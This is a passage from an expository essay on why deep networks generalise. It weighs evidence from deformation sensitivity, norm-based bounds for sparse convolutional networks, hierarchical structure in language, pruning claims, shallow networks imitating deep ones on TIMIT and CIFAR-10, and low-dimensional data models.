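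The link between depth and test error was much weaker. In a fully connected network with four hidden layers, $R_f$ even rose during training, so depth alone did not produce the effect. A low $R_f$ does not mean that deformations have little absolute effect. With more training data, the networks became more sensitive to noise, and in some cases to deformations.

These measurements describe trained networks and do not show that the labels have a hierarchy. Petrini and colleagues give a simple example with no hierarchy, in which the label depends on only one of 30 coordinates. A network with one hidden layer learns to ignore the other 29, and its version of $R_f$ falls in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples.

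Insensitivity to these deformations also cannot explain learning in high dimensions by itself, because it removes too few dimensions. In the setting used to compare architectures, eight random numbers determine each deformation, so ignoring them would remove at most eight of the 3,072 dimensions around any one image. A low $R_f$ is more likely a sign that the network has learned useful features than the whole reason it generalises.

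### Error bounds for sparsely connected networks

Researchers have also studied whether sparse connections can account for the low error of real networks with more parameters than examples. Bounds based on the size of the weights can apply to such networks, but older ones were very large for convolutional layers because they treated each layer as one big matrix. They therefore counted the layer's small set of weights, the kernel, once for every patch of the image. Xu, Rangamani and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamics in Deep Classifiers Trained with the Square Loss*, and Galanti, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Norm-based Generalization Bounds for Compositionally Sparse Neural Networks*, derived bounds that count each kernel only once.

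For a binary-tree network with 1,024 inputs and ten layers, Galanti and colleagues' bound is about six million times smaller than the older one. Their bound does not rely on weight sharing. If the weights differ between patches, it uses the largest norm in each layer. The product of these norms over all layers is $\rho$, and the bound on the test error grows in proportion to $\rho/\sqrt n$.

Xu and colleagues trained a network with 3.5 million parameters to distinguish two CIFAR-10 classes. They describe their bounds as vacuous by "only" an order of magnitude. A vacuous bound is above 100% and therefore uninformative. Galanti and colleagues trained networks with five and six layers of weights on two classes from a larger set of synthetic CIFAR-like images.

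| Training examples | $\rho/\sqrt n$, five layers | Test error | $\rho/\sqrt n$, six layers | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.6 | 8.7% | 8.3 | 8.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.68 | 4.8% | 3.0 | 3.2% |
| 182,394 | 0.15 | 2.6% | 0.61 | 1.9% |

The values of $\rho/\sqrt n$ leave out other factors in the theorem, so they make the bound look closer to informative than it is. For the five-layer network, the factor for depth is at least 6.4, and the factor for patch size is at least 2.5 if the images have length one and larger if they are longer. The full bound is therefore above 10 for 10,000 examples and above 2 for 182,394. The theorem also assumes a perfect fit to the training data, but the five-layer network misclassified 3.5% of its 10,000 training images. The six-layer network had the lower test error but the larger $\rho/\sqrt n$. A smaller value therefore need not mean a better network,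 although the comparison is not clean because the two networks used different training settings.

Xu and colleagues provide a more useful clue about the data. Their networks needed a larger $\rho$ to fit the labels when more of them were random. So networks with local patches fit the true labels more easily, which suggests that the true labels have some local structure. How much of this structure is hierarchical is still unclear. On handwritten digits, Galanti and colleagues found that extra layers generally reduced both $\rho/\sqrt n$ and the gap between training and test error, but all the networks were already deep.

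### Hierarchy in language

For text, the tree-shaped model of Das and colleagues (2026) gives more direct evidence about the data. It does well with short contexts, which suggests that a hierarchy captures most of what is predictable over short distances in simple stories. Its poorer results on longer contexts suggest that this kind of tree misses some of the structure that deep transformers can use.

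Studies show that some large language models compute answers in stages. Lindsey and co-authors (2025), cited by Danhofer and colleagues, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas and traced internal features for "Texas" that contributed to the answer, "Austin". This is good evidence that the network combines intermediate results, at least on a question written to require two steps. It does not show how much ordinary text has such a structure, or whether a shallower network could predict that text equally well.

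As a test for transformers, Poggio's 2026 essay predicts that we can delete most of the weights in their feed-forward layers, leaving each unit with a small number of connections that does not grow with the width of the network. The essay mentions reports of models that still work after losing up to 99% of their weights, but cites no experiment. The prediction also does not follow from the computability theorem. Multiplying by a matrix with no zeros is efficiently computable, so even a network with dense weights computes a compositionally sparse function. Successful pruning would therefore be evidence about the network's connections, not about the target function.

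### Shallow networks that imitate deep ones

If real tasks need depth, shallow networks should fail on them however we train them. In *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, Ba and Caruana (2013) tested this by training a deep network and then training a shallow one to reproduce its outputs. On TIMIT, a speech task in which the network identifies short units of sound, the shallow networks became as accurate as some deep ones, in some cases with the same number of parameters. Shallow networks trained on the original labels could not match the deep networks.

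So at least on that task, the deep network had learned a function that a shallow network of similar size can represent. This counts against the claim that a small shallow network cannot perform the task, but depth may still help a network generalise from limited data. The deep network's outputs carry more information than the labels because they include a score for every class, and it can label as many extra inputs as we like. Imitation may therefore work by giving the shallow network the extra information it would need to learn the task alone. The deep network's scores may also be easier to fit by gradient descent than the labels.

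Shallow networks did less well on images. Urban, Geras and colleagues (2016), in *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?*, point out that the earlier CIFAR-10 student needed a convolutional layer and 30 times as many parameters as its teacher, and was still several percentage points less accurate. The teacher itself was much less accurate than the best networks of the time.

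Urban and colleagues repeated the experiment with a stronger teacher, a group of 16 deep networks with a combined accuracy of 93.8%. They gave the students between 1 million and 31.6 million parameters and searched systematically for the best training settings. For comparison, they also trained networks with 10 million parameters on the original labels. Even when they imitated the teacher, students with about as many parameters as the deep networks needed several convolutional layers to reach high accuracy, though fewer than the teacher had.

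| Convolutional layers | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 84.6% |
| 2 | 88.9% |
| 3 | 91.2% |
| 4 | 91.75% |

Imitation improved on all of these figures. The second layer added 4.3 points and the fourth only about half a point, so most of the benefit came from the first few layers. Even the network with one convolutional layer had a fully connected layer of ReLUs, which makes it deep by the definition used here, so the table only compares deep networks of different depths.

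The researchers could generate as much teacher-labelled data as they wanted, so a shortage of labels probably does not explain why the students failed on images. The students may have had too few parameters to represent the function, or training may have failed to find it. The systematic search makes poor settings a less likely cause, but training could still have failed for a reason common to all the settings. Easier optimisation therefore remains a rival explanation for the benefit of depth.

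### Low-dimensional data

Real inputs may also be easier to learn from because they lie near a low-dimensional surface. Danhofer and colleagues object that the map from each input to its position on the surface may be hard to learn, and that real data often depart from the smooth surfaces that theorists study. They concede that low-dimensional data and composition may both be necessary for a full explanation.

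A more specific version is the multi-index model, $f(x)=g(Ax)$, where the matrix $A$ reduces the input to a few weighted sums. One hidden layer can learn which sums matter, so this structure would favour feature learning without requiring depth. The model does not seem to fit images well. Petrini and colleagues cite experiments in which fully connected networks tended to classify images best under lazy training, when their features barely changed. If a few weighted sums of pixels determined the label, networks that learned those sums should have done better than lazily trained ones.
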